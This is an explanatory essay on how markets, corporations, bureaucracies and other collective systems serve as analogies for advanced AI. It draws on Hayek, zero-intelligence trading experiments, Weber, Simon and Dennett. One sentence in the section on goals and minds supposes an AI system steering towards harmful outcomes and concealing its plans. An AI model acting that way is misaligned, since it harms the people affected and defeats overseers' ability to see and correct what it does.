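# Corporations, markets, bureaucracies, electorates, evolution and immune systems as analogies for advanced AI

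## In what sense can a market or an immune system be called intelligent?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with markets, corporations, bureaucracies, electorates, biological evolution and immune systems. These older systems solve problems that no one person could, although nobody inside them understands the whole. Some people find the comparison reassuring because humanity has long lived with such systems, while others point to the harm the systems have done. Both groups assume that AI and the older systems share something important, which they usually call "intelligence".

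Ant colonies show on a small scale what "intelligent" might mean here. In *Self-organized Shortcuts in the Argentine Ant* (1989), Simon Goss and colleagues connected a nest to a food source with a bridge that split into two branches, one twice as long as the other. Each ant laid a scent trail as it walked and tended to follow the stronger scent at the fork. Ants that happened to take the short branch got back sooner, so scent built up faster there and drew more ants, until nearly all of them went that way. The colony had found the shorter route without any ant comparing the two branches. *All intelligence is collective intelligence* (Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues, 2023) collects many similar cases. The members of the group need not cooperate. Some locust swarms may march because each insect tries to eat the one ahead and flees the one behind, and the march can still bring the swarm to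 better feeding.

The six systems compared with AI work differently from it. In a market, people buy and sell, and the resulting prices guide what everyone makes and uses. A corporation hires people and owns property in its own name, and can build an airliner that no employee could design alone. A bureaucracy handles large numbers of cases through written rules, forms and a hierarchy of offices. An electorate uses a counting rule to turn millions of separate votes into one decision. Evolution by natural selection changes a population as inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common. An immune system finds and destroys germs, including ones that none of the animal's ancestors ever encountered.

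### Goals, representations and minds

From here on, "intelligence" means taking in information and choosing actions that reach an outcome across varied conditions. "Choosing" means only that the system could do several things and that which one it does depends on the information. The definition does not require understanding or consciousness. Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees and can be narrow, so a system can be very intelligent about one thing and useless at everything else.

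Falandays and colleagues instead define collective intelligence by three conditions. There must be a group of individuals, they must have some way to interact, and they must organise themselves in ways that lead to behaviour adaptive for the group. They argue that a brain also meets these conditions, because it is a group of neurons, and conclude that all intelligence is collective. If they are right, it isn't odd to call a market intelligent. But "adaptive for the group" describes a colony better than a market, which can coordinate trade in harmful goods such as opium as smoothly as trade in wheat. Also, two systems made of interacting parts need not be good at the same tasks, or at any task.

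A system is goal-directed if it behaves so that it reaches a certain outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. This describes only its behaviour. It is a further claim that something inside the system represents the outcome, as a business plan represents next year's sales, and a third that the system has a mind, with beliefs and perhaps experiences. People often confuse these claims, and a system that represents its goal is not necessarily better at reaching it than one that doesn't. The position of a thermostat's dial represents the wanted temperature, so the thermostat represents its goal in a limited sense, but all it can do to reach that goal is switch a heater on and off. Evolution has produced eyes many times in separate lineages, although nothing in the process represents an eye.

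Much of the worry about AI depends only on the claim about behaviour, because a system that reliably steers towards a bad outcome does harm whether or not it has a mind. Arguments that an AI system might conceal its plans also depend on the system having internal plans.

The six systems also differ in ways that affect what we can infer from them. Each keeps some options and drops others, and the last column below gives the standard that determines which it keeps.

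| System | Designed or evolved? | Central decision-maker? | What it selects on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Customs that grew up, within designed laws | No | Profit and loss |
| Corporation | Designed, then pruned by competition | Yes, a board and chief executive | Returns to owners, and internal targets |
| Bureaucracy | Designed | Yes, within its rules | Fit with rules and categories |
| Electorate | Designed voting rules | No | Votes |
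| Evolution | Neither: it is itself the process of evolving | No | Reproductive success |
| Immune system | Evolved | No | Binding to foreign molecules, sparing the body's own |

Present-day AI is only partly designed. Engineers design the training procedure and choose the measure of success, but they do not write the resulting behaviour.

### Dennett's stance and the thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when it is appropriate to talk of a system's goals. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) concerns systems whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He compared this way of predicting with two others, which the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird sketches in *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books. We predict the weather from physical causes (the physical stance) and a computer's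 behaviour from what its makers built it to do (the design stance). We predict what an organism will do by assuming that it is rational and has beliefs relevant to its goals (the intentional stance).

In practice, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and wants. This works rather well for firms. If an airline wants profit and expects fuel to stay expensive, we can predict fairly reliably that it will retire its least fuel-efficient aircraft, even without knowing who sits on its board.

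Dennett's strategy of predicting behaviour from beliefs and wants also works on thermostats. The thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, "believes" that it is at 17, and so turns on the heating. Dennett largely accepted this consequence, since he held that any system the strategy predicts well is a believer in the full sense. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett observes in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that this permissive view "makes some people's blood boil". He asks why anyone should explain behaviour by thoughts and wants when chemical explanations cover more cases and are more fundamental. His answer is that an explanation by wants is justified when it unites behaviour that mechanical explanations treat separately, which is a better reason than ignorance of the chemistry. A thermostat fails this test because a single mechanism explains everything it does, so talk of its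 wants adds nothing.

An immune system is a much better example of something that reaches one end by different means. Antibodies block a virus, immune cells kill infected cells, and the body runs a fever. These mechanisms have little in common except that they help clear the infection. Markets are a harder case. When copper runs short, mines reopen, scrap dealers raise their offers and plumbers switch to plastic pipe. These responses look like many means to one end, but an economist could fairly argue that a single mechanism, the price of copper, drives them all.

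Dennett himself gave a different defence in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He imagined Martians who can compute the movements of every human body from physics alone. If attributing beliefs is only an aid for weaker predictors, then to the Martians people are no more believers than thermostats are. Dennett answered that the Martians would miss objective patterns in human behaviour that show up only from the intentional stance. This is a decent reason to count people as believers, but it doesn't rule out thermostats.

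For anyone reasoning about AI, there may be a more serious problem than the thermostat. A description in terms of goals can fit everything a system has done so far and still fail in new conditions, because it may not match what causes the behaviour. In another version of their experiment, Goss and colleagues offered the ants only the long branch for half an hour and then added the short one. The colony mostly stayed on the long branch, where the scent was already strong. An observer who had concluded from the original experiment that the colony "wants the shortest route" would have expected it to switch to the short branch. Knowing about the scent trails would have led to the correct prediction.

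### From Hobbes to a fellowship in Cape Town

The comparison is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an artificial man, with the sovereign as its soul, officials as its joints, reward and punishment as its nerves, and civil war as its death. People had made it to protect themselves, so it had a known purpose by which they could judge whether it had failed.

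In his newspaper letter "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), the novelist Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, described machinery as a new kind of life that was improving far faster than animals do. He predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In *Erewhon* (1872), he answered the objection that machines cannot breed by pointing out that red clover cannot breed without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system. His worry persists in the modern idea of superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds across nearly all cognitive tasks. A market does not meet that definition because, although it sets the price of copper better than any economist, it cannot do other cognitive tasks such as translating a letter.

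Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), called bureaus, armies, laboratories and corporations "machines of flesh and blood" in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He warned that people would not get the right answers from these or from metal machines if they asked the wrong questions. In 1960 he added that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

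Alignment, as researchers now use the word, is at its core the degree to which a system pursues what the people it is meant to serve want. *Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) defines it more strictly, calling a system aligned if and only if it reliably or accurately implements human values. Treating alignment as a matter of degree better suits a comparison between AI and institutions, because no ministry or company serves its public perfectly and some do it better than others.

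The comparison has also had an organised research programme since 2022, called Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS). Nora Ammann writes in *PIBBSS* (2022) that its purpose is to bring knowledge from fields that study intelligent behaviour in natural systems to AI alignment. The early reasoning was that alignment researchers were working on a problem that did not exist yet, in a technology nobody had built, so they had to borrow from existing systems. The programme pairs an alignment researcher with, for example, an ecologist or a linguist for about three months. It has more than 73 alumni and plans a group in Cape Town from November 2026, according to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* (2026). Danzig (2022) goes further in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, classing machines, bureaucracies and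 markets as members of one family.

### How an argument by analogy works

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same pattern of relations holds among two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. A market's lack of neurons is therefore no objection to comparing it with a brain. An argument by analogy adds an inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), it starts from known similarities between a source (the familiar system) and a target (the less familiar one), and concludes that the target plausibly shares some further feature of the source, or has something like it. Thomas Reid argued this way in 1785 that other planets might well have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does.

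The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in two columns, one for the source and one for the target, and sorted the entries using John Maynard Keynes's terms. The positive analogy consists of known similarities, and the negative analogy of known differences. A difference that bears on the conclusion is a disanalogy in the sense that matters for AI. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target. Hesse's favourite example compares a gas with a box of billiard balls. Balls and molecules both move and collide (positive), but only balls have colours (negative). When physicists took up the model, they had not yet checked whether molecules shared the balls' other features (neutral). Every conclusion of an argument by analogy comes from the neutral analogy.

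Counting similarities does not show whether an analogy's conclusion is sound. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour flock together is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no one has produced an acceptable general rule for these inferences. Hesse's requirements are still a useful check. In the source, the shared features should be causally connected to the inferred feature, and the target should not be known to lack anything essential to that connection.

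Her causal requirement may be too strict for science in general. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and guessed, without knowing a cause, that pointed rods would attract lightning too. But he concluded from the list only that the guess should be tested ("Let the experiment be made").

He was using an analogy to suggest a hypothesis, which only has to be worth testing. The standard for illustration is even lower. Someone who explains a misaligned AI system by pointing to a factory that pollutes a river only wants to be understood, so any vivid example will do. An analogy used as evidence has to meet a higher standard. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a twisted beam by measuring water in pipes, which worked because the same equations govern both. Comparisons between AI and institutions seldom come with shared equations,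 so most of them are closer to Reid's analogy about the planets.

LaCroix and Bengio are unusually open about their premises, and their paper makes a good specimen for that reason. They also argue in the less common direction, from AI to the economy:

- Machine-learning systems and economic agents are both complex, adaptive, and seek to optimise some reward under constraints.
- In both cases the ideal actions would benefit society as a whole.
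- In both cases the people in charge cannot write down everything they want in advance. In AI this is the alignment problem. In economics it is the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests.
- In machine learning, implicit specifications (an objective to optimise) work better than explicit rules.
- So implicit specifications plausibly work better for economic agents too, for instance broad legal principles that a human judge interprets.

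LaCroix and Bengio judge the argument strong, because the similarities are many and structural and the conclusion is modest. They also say that they have not listed any negative analogy (relevant differences between deep learning and the economy), and the argument is weakest here. They say deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on data, beat hand-written rules partly because some skills are too complex to put into a short list of rules. The same may well be true of decent conduct by companies. They also attribute its success to engineers optimising these systems instead of hand-crafting them. The economy has no obvious counterpart to this, because a regulator cannot run a bank through a million practice crises and adjust it after each one. Companies also lobby to change the laws that bind them. LaCroix and Bengio mention lobbying as a sign that those laws do hold profits down,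 but it is also a difference, since a network learning to translate Japanese cannot lobby to change its training objective.

Their conclusion can still stand as a hypothesis despite all this, and people can test it without any analogy. International accounting standards rely more on principles and American ones more on detailed rules, so researchers can compare how often companies have found ways around each.

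## How do markets use knowledge that no trader has?

When a copper shortage raises the price of copper, plumbers switch to plastic pipe, and most of them don't know why the price rose. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought this ignorance was the most remarkable thing about markets, and he explained it with the example of tin in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945).

Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a large tin mine closes. Either way, less tin remains for everyone else and its price rises. A canning firm sees that tin costs more and uses less or switches to a substitute, without needing to know which of the two happened. The price of the substitute then rises, and its users economise in turn. The adjustment spreads to substitutes for the substitute and to everything that contains tin, although only a handful of people know what started it. The price is a coarse-graining, a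 summary that drops most of the detail. Hayek compared the people who rely on it to an engineer watching a few dials.

Hayek mostly had in mind knowledge of local circumstances rather than scientific knowledge. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts are soon out of date, and they disappear from statistics because statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that no central board could gather these facts and act on them in time. The people on the spot have to decide, and prices give them the little they need to know about the rest of the world.

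Hayek thought it very significant that the cause of the shortage does not matter to the users of tin. It doesn't matter to a canning firm deciding how much tin to buy this week, but a firm deciding whether to rebuild its factory for aluminium would want to know whether the mine closed because of a strike or because the ore ran out. Prices for tin to be delivered in later years give only part of the answer. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), calls the conditions under which prices are all that a decision-maker needs "so extreme as to be absurd".

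### A market small enough to check

Imagine four buyers and four sellers who each want to trade one unit of some good. The good is worth 10, 8, 6 and 4 to the buyers, so the first would pay anything up to 10. Supplying it costs the sellers 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each person knows only their own figure. The price determines who is willing to trade:

| Price | Willing buyers (by value) | Willing sellers (by cost) |
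|---|---|---|
| 4.50 | 10, 8, 6 | 3 |
| 5.50 | 10, 8, 6 | 3, 5 |
| 6.50 | 10, 8 | 3, 5 |
| 7.50 | 10, 8 | 3, 5, 7 |
| 8.50 | 10 | 3, 5, 7 |

At 5.50, three buyers compete for two units, so a buyer who would otherwise miss out has a reason to offer more. At 7.50, three sellers compete for two buyers, so a seller who would otherwise miss out has a reason to ask for less. Between 6 and 7, there are two buyers and two sellers, and two trades take place. The total gain is the value of the goods to the buyers minus the cost of supplying them, or (10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = 10. No other set of trades yields as much. A third trade would add the buyer who values a unit at 6 and the seller whose cost is 7, which would lower the total by 1.

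Every trade can benefit both sides without the total gain being as large as possible. Suppose the buyer at 10 meets the seller at 9, and the buyers at 8, 6 and 4 meet the sellers at 7, 5 and 3, respectively. Each pair can agree on a price that leaves both better off, but the total gain is only 4. It is this small because the trades now include two more units, which cost 7 and 9 to supply, and two more buyers, who value theirs at only 6 and 4.

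In a 1948 experiment, the economist Edward Chamberlin had buyers and sellers meet at random and haggle. Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* recounts that prices fluctuated and the traders obtained only a fraction of the possible gain. In 1962 Vernon Smith made all bids, offers and trades public, and prices quickly approached the level at which supply matches demand. He used a continuous double auction, in which buyers can bid and sellers can make offers at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as a bid and an offer meet.

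### Traders that bid at random

Smith's result did not show how much of the success was due to the people. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested this by replacing the people with programs. Sunder (2023) recounts in *The importance of structural rationality* that students in his course on program trading had written trading programs and wanted them to compete against one of his. He and Gode wrote a one-line strategy in which a seller asked a random price between its cost and 200, and a buyer bid a random price between 0 and its value. The program had no memory, did not learn and did not try to maximise its profit. A market of 12 copies did so well that the two men spent months looking for a bug, but none of the many they found changed the result.

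Gode and Sunder, in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), compared three kinds of trader under five patterns of supply and demand: graduate business students, random programs that could not propose a price that would lose them money, and random programs without this restriction, which might bid 150 for something worth 40 to them. They measured efficiency, the share of the largest possible total gain that the traders obtained. According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, the students and the constrained programs both came close to 99%, while the unconstrained programs did no better than about 90%.

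The small auction shows why random bids can do so well. The buyer who values the good at 10 bids above 4 in 60% of attempts, while the buyer who values it at 4 never does. Since the highest bid takes priority, the good tends to go to the people who value it most. The buyer who values it at 6 will sometimes outbid the one who values it at 8, but that loses only 2 in value. The larger the loss a trader would cause by making a trade, the less likely that trader is to make one.

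Sunder also used a simplified model to calculate how much each rule raises the market's minimum efficiency. With no price system, efficiency can fall to zero. It is at least 75% when bids are binding and the highest bid has priority, and at least 81% when sellers can also make offers. He concludes that a kind of intelligence "appears to be embedded in the rules and structure of markets".

It is less clear whether the ban on loss-making trades belongs to the market or to the traders. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint and counted it as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat object that no market could impose it. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because the auctioneer doesn't know what it is worth to her. Enforcing the ban would take interrogations, searches and confiscation.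 They seem to be right. If the refusal to trade at a loss comes from the traders, the experiment shows, surprisingly, that a market can work when its traders have very little rationality, but it doesn't show that a market can work when they have none.

Each program was also given exactly what the good was worth to it, which people have to work out for themselves. An airline bidding for an aircraft, for example, has to forecast fuel prices and passenger numbers for twenty years.

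The claim that prices converge is weaker than the claim about efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat find that, within a typical trading period, the prices paid by constrained random programs have a standard deviation of 8.53, against 1.70 for people and 1.74 for programs that learned in a simple way from past bids and offers. Cliff and Bruten's *Zero is Not Enough* demonstrates that even the average price can be wrong in markets where supply and demand are asymmetric. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the efficiency result but finds that it depends on a subtle assumption about the trading protocol that earlier work had missed.

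Over successive days, the human traders' individual profits also moved slightly closer to what economic theory predicts, while the programs' profits did not. Ladley reports this as a likely effect of memory or strategy. In this kind of auction, the rules and the refusal to take losses explain most of the total gain, while learning steadies prices and affects who gets how much. An efficient market is therefore not evidence that its traders are clever, and the same traders may do badly under other rules, as Chamberlin's experiment shows.

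### Markets that produce a probability

A prediction market exists to produce a price, whereas in most markets the price is a by-product of people trying to get goods. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 60 cents, someone who puts the candidate's chance at 70% expects to gain 10 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts it at 50% sells, which pushes it down. People read the resulting price as a probability. One trader may have seen a private poll, and another may know that a local party has run out of money. Both move the price without telling anyone their reasons, just as the first firms to hear about the tin mine do.

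The University of Iowa has run small markets of this kind since 1988. Some of its contracts pay in proportion to a party's share of the vote, so their price forecasts that share and is easy to compare with a poll. In *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (2008), Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the market with 964 polls from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time, and it did especially well more than 100 days before the vote.

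But a poll measures how people would vote today, while the market forecasts election day. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien (2008) therefore used the record of earlier elections to turn each poll into a forecast, and found that these forecasts beat the market. The traders could also read the polls, so their 74% probably shows that they interpreted polls better than someone who takes them at face value. That is useful, but less impressive than discovering something pollsters could not have known.

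### Could a planner do the same?

Hayek wrote his essay during a long dispute about socialism. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that a society without private ownership of factories and raw materials would have no market in them, and therefore no prices for them and no way to tell whether a new railway was worth the steel. The Polish economist Oskar Lange credited Mises with pointing out the problem, but replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up, and the managers of state firms would take those prices as given. By 1967 Lange thought a computer could solve the whole system of equations for these prices in less than a second.

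Hayek's objection to central planning is that no single mind has all the facts, so a fast computer does not answer it. He agreed that if one mind did have them, the best allocation would follow by logic, but he accused economists who start from "given" data of assuming the problem away. Firms also have reasons to lie to planners about what they can produce.

Shalizi assumes the planners have their data and asks whether they could do the calculations. He uses linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for planning production. The planner chooses quantities *y*, one for each product, to maximize *v* · *y* while keeping *Cy* ≤ *x*. The vector *x* lists the available resources, *C* gives the amount of each resource needed to make a unit of each product, and *v* gives the relative worth of the products. With the fastest methods Shalizi knew of, the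 number of steps grows roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities to choose.

The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products. Shalizi supposes, generously, that a computer can solve a planning problem of that size in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to distinguish between places. A thousand places would multiply the number of variables by 1,000 and the computation by 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion. The computer would then need roughly a thousand years to produce one plan.

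That figure is very sensitive to the exponent. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose number of steps grows roughly as *n*^2.37. On Shalizi's other assumptions, it would cut the thousand years to about five months, although nobody has made it practical. This fits his view in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a reply to critics, that the obstacle is scale rather than principle. One critic had cited work by Paul Cockshott that seemed to make central planning tractable. Shalizi answers that Cockshott's 1990 method only adds up the resources a finished plan requires, when the hard part is choosing what to make and how.

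Setting only the prices, as Lange proposed, does not make the calculation easier, because as far as anyone knows the best prices are as hard to compute as the best plan. Markets face the same difficulty, and Shalizi doubts that trading passes on enough information to find a single set of ideal prices quickly. He cites work by Rob Axtell showing that people who trade in pairs can reach an equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only as *n*². For a thousandfold larger economy, the work then grows by a factor of a million instead of 30 billion. But the result depends on who happened to trade with whom, so trading in pairs is fast partly because it solves an easier problem than finding a single set of ideal prices.

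Fixed costs cause problems for both planners and markets. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a great deal of fuel even if it is nearly empty, so a planner cannot scale it down smoothly to nothing. No general method finds the best plan under such conditions, and the theorems showing that competitive markets are efficient also fail.

Planning works on a smaller scale, and market economies contain a lot of it. Shalizi quotes Herbert Simon's thought experiment about a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor sees mostly green, because most people work inside organisations where managers direct their work.

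### Does a market have a goal?

The planner has to decide on *v*, the relative worth of towels, nappies and everything else. In a market, what people are able and willing to pay determines it. The values of 10, 8, 6 and 4 in the small auction are offers of money, not measures of need. If the good is a medicine, the buyer at 4 may be both the sickest and the poorest of the four. With more money she might offer 12 and be the first to get it. The auction produces the largest total gain in either case, but that total depends on how much money each buyer has. Shalizi objects that markets therefore rank the whims of the rich above the needs of the poor, though he blames great inequality for this rather than exchange itself. The total also leaves out harm to anyone who isn't trading, such as the neighbours of a smoky factory.

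The small auction fits the earlier definition of a goal-directed system fairly well. It tends towards the same two trades whether the first bids are high or low. If the cheapest seller drops out, the price moves to between 7 and 8, where the remaining traders again make the largest total gain available to them, now 6. None of the traders needs to aim at that total, and Gode and Sunder's programs did not.

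It is much harder to say what outcome a whole economy moves towards. A firm's goal is profit, but profits are claims on goods that other people produce, and Shalizi points out that an economy cannot sensibly maximise its claims on itself. The largest total gain is a better candidate, but unlike a thermostat's setting, it changes as the system runs. Each round of trading makes some people richer and others poorer, which changes what they can offer in the next round and so changes which outcome counts as best. Prices can also move suddenly away from anything that looks like a goal, as American share prices did for some minutes in the Flash Crash of 2010.

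Farrell (2023) argues in *Shoggoths amongst us* that markets have collective tendencies that nobody in particular wants, but that they cannot make choices on their own behalf. A market does choose in the thin sense defined earlier, because it could send the tin to either of two factories and the bids determine which one gets it. But Farrell is right that it does not choose on its own behalf. Nothing in the price of tin depends on whether the tin market survives, although the people who earn a living there may fight to keep it open.

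Treating a market as if it wanted the largest total gain can still be useful, provided one knows its rules. The people in Chamberlin's and Smith's experiments all wanted to buy at low prices or sell at high ones. An observer who treated both markets as if they wanted the largest total gain would have predicted Smith's results well and Chamberlin's badly.

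## How do corporations and bureaucracies act on aims that no member holds?

Inside firms, people do most of their work without bargaining over each task. An airline manager who wants a mechanic to work on landing gear instead of engines just tells him to. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, uses the example of a secretary to explain why both sides accept this. When an employer hires her, he does not know which letters he will want her to type, and she has no great preference for typing one letter over another. So they agree on a wage and leave the choice of letters to him.

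A secretary may type letters whose purpose she neither shares nor knows, and a large organisation employs thousands of people in her position. Such an organisation could pursue an aim that most of its members don't hold, because they only have to follow instructions. It is harder to see how it could pursue an aim that nobody in it holds, including the managers.

### Files, offices and rules

The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of how large organisations run. Weber (1921), in *Bureaucracy*, lists six features:

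- Each office has fixed duties and limited powers, and only people with set qualifications can fill it.
- Higher offices supervise lower ones, and members of the public can appeal from a lower office to a higher one.
- Officials work from written documents, which the office keeps.
- Officials have specialist training.
- The job takes up an official's full working capacity.
- Officials follow general rules that a newcomer can learn.

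This is an "ideal type", a deliberately pure model for comparison with real offices. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, add that its officials are impersonal and hold their posts on merit.

In a pension office run on these lines, one clerk might check the claimant's age against a birth certificate, a second work out the pension from a record of contributions, and a third authorise the payment. The file carries each result to the next desk. Like a price, the file is a coarse-graining, a summary that leaves out nearly everything about the claimant. None of the clerks needs to know why parliament chose 66 as the pension age. If the second clerk falls ill, a substitute can continue from the file.

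Weber contrasted modern bureaucracy with older states such as the Mongol empire, whose rulers gave important tasks to companions and court servants whose powers were not precisely defined. A modern official owes loyalty to the purpose of the office and not to a person. In *Economy and Society* (English edition, 1968), Weber says that an occupying army therefore needs to replace only the top officials, because the rest will go on working. Bismarck had made his fellow ministers completely dependent on him, and when he resigned he was surprised to see them carry on without concern.

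Weber thought a bureaucracy depends more on people's habits than on its documents. Followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin hoped to end domination by destroying public documents. Weber called this naive, because officials and citizens would keep following the rules they were used to even if the files burned.

Weber also noticed that a bureaucracy's officials depend on it for their living and so share an interest in keeping it going. They have this interest even though the bureaucracy serves an invader as readily as a king and so seems to have no aim of its own. When the official aim is vague, as "reasons of state" usually is, he thought the bureaucracy's interest in its own power settles the doubtful cases. A ministry can therefore drift towards something that no law requires and no minister asked for, although its officials may want it.

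### Dividing a goal until people can handle it

Simon started from the limits of individual reasoning. Textbook rationality requires a person to know every option, work out the consequences of each and compare them on a single scale. Nobody can do this for a city budget. Simon described three ways to cope with this. People can "satisfice", which means searching only until they find an option that is good enough. They can replace an abstract goal with sub-goals whose achievement they can observe. For example, an airline can tell a mechanic to inspect a certain engine every 500 hours rather than to "provide safe and affordable travel". People can also divide a decision among specialists and coordinate them through communication and authority.

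The mechanic also has to accept the sub-goal. According to *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019), Simon held that managers influence their subordinates through training, loyalty to the organisation, and formal authority, which rests on the power to hire and fire.

Simon came to these ideas by studying Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934–35, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the objectives and not to be competing for power, yet they argued constantly over how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising play. In economic theory, they should have compared the benefit of spending one more dollar on each, but nobody knew how to measure that benefit. Each man had mistaken his own department's sub-goal for the overall goal. The public works man saw a playground as a green space in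 a grey city, while the recreation man saw it as a place where children played together with adult guidance.

In a later study, Simon and a colleague gave executives from one business the same written case and asked what the company's main problem was. Sales and accounting executives mostly found a sales problem, while manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organisation. So dividing up a goal also changes what people notice. A budget that results from such a dispute may match nobody's idea of a good playground. A sub-goal can also do harm, as when Wells Fargo's staff met sales targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for.

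### Replacing the crew of an aircraft carrier

Flight operations on an American aircraft carrier severely test whether a procedure can outlast the people who carry it out. Aircraft take off and land on a short, moving deck, among fuel and live bombs, and many of the crew are about 20 years old. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, report that almost the entire crew changes about every 40 months, yet the ship keeps working at a high level. Probably nobody in the Navy knows all the tasks involved.

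Rochlin and his colleagues found that the Navy's many written rules are far from sufficient to explain this, though a reader of Weber might expect them to be. The manuals describe single tasks in detail and forbid actions that have gone wrong before, but they rarely explain how to fit the tasks together. Even ships of the same class differ, so each crew has to learn by trial and error how to position aircraft on its own deck. The people who know how to do this teach it in person. Chief petty officers with long experience move between similar ships, and many officers have served on other carriers. Newcomers arrive a few at a time, so they always work alongside people who know the ship, and at any moment nearly everyone aboard is both teaching and learning.

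The crew has trouble when this chain breaks. One of the researchers watched a new carrier leave the shipyard and was struck by how much the crew had to learn before serious flying could start. On another ship, the Navy cut the training period by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks were visibly higher.

The crew also departs from Weber's model in who can give orders. On paper, the ship has a steep hierarchy, but the most junior sailor on the flight deck has a duty to halt flights when he sees danger, without asking a superior, and nobody punishes him if he turns out to be wrong.

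Rochlin and his colleagues also credit the constant turnover with making the ships more reliable, because it prevents complacency. That is plausible, but they had no similar carriers with stable crews to compare. They have much better evidence for the more basic point that a way of working can survive the departure of everyone who practises it, provided that they don't all leave at once.

### What a corporation adds

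A corporation can own ships because the law treats it as a person. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) explains that legal personhood is a neutral device that lets an entity hold rights and duties. It doesn't imply that the entity has a mind. Newborn babies are also legal persons, although they cannot sign contracts.

If every shareholder of a shipping company sells their shares and every employee leaves, the company still has its ships, debts and contracts. It can also outlive all of these people, which gives its investments longer to grow. Money that earns 5% a year grows sevenfold in 40 years, about the length of a career, and roughly 130-fold in a century.

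The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for making corporate decisions. This structure combines the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision that belongs to the corporation. Suppose three directors vote for a new factory in Spain. One owes the chairman a favour, another would like to live there, and the third wants to annoy a rival. The board followed its rules, and the factory fits the company's policy of expanding in southern Europe. On French's view, the company built the factory in order to expand, although no director voted for it for that reason.

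The company's stated reason may be only something written for the annual report. But if Spanish sales collapse and the board closes the factory, even though the directors' private motives (the favour and the rivalry) are as strong as ever, then the stated reason has some influence over what the company does. If the board keeps the factory open for those private motives, the stated reason has no influence.

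A court can also hold a corporation to an aim against the wishes of the person who controls it. Henry Ford, who owned most of the Ford Motor Company, wanted to keep back profits to expand production and lower the price of cars. Two other shareholders sued, and in 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and that directors may choose how to pursue that aim but may not change it. The duty is looser in practice. *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) cites legal scholars who argue that directors may also serve employees, customers and the community if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interest.

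### Does a corporation meet the definition of an intelligent agent?

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that people already share the world with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations. He uses the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which counts a thing as an agent if we can regard it as sensing its surroundings and using some kind of machinery or limbs ("actuators") to affect them. By this definition, a supermarket chain perceives through its tills and stock counts, and acts through its staff, lorries and bank account.

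That alone is weak evidence, because a thermostat meets the same definition. Kuipers's account of knowledge and inference is better evidence. A corporation keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but most of it in the minds and skills of its members, much as a carrier does. It makes inferences through set business processes, and also when one employee proposes something and others check the proposal against the company's goals before anyone acts. Such a company takes in information and chooses actions that reach an outcome under varied conditions, so it is intelligent in the sense used here.

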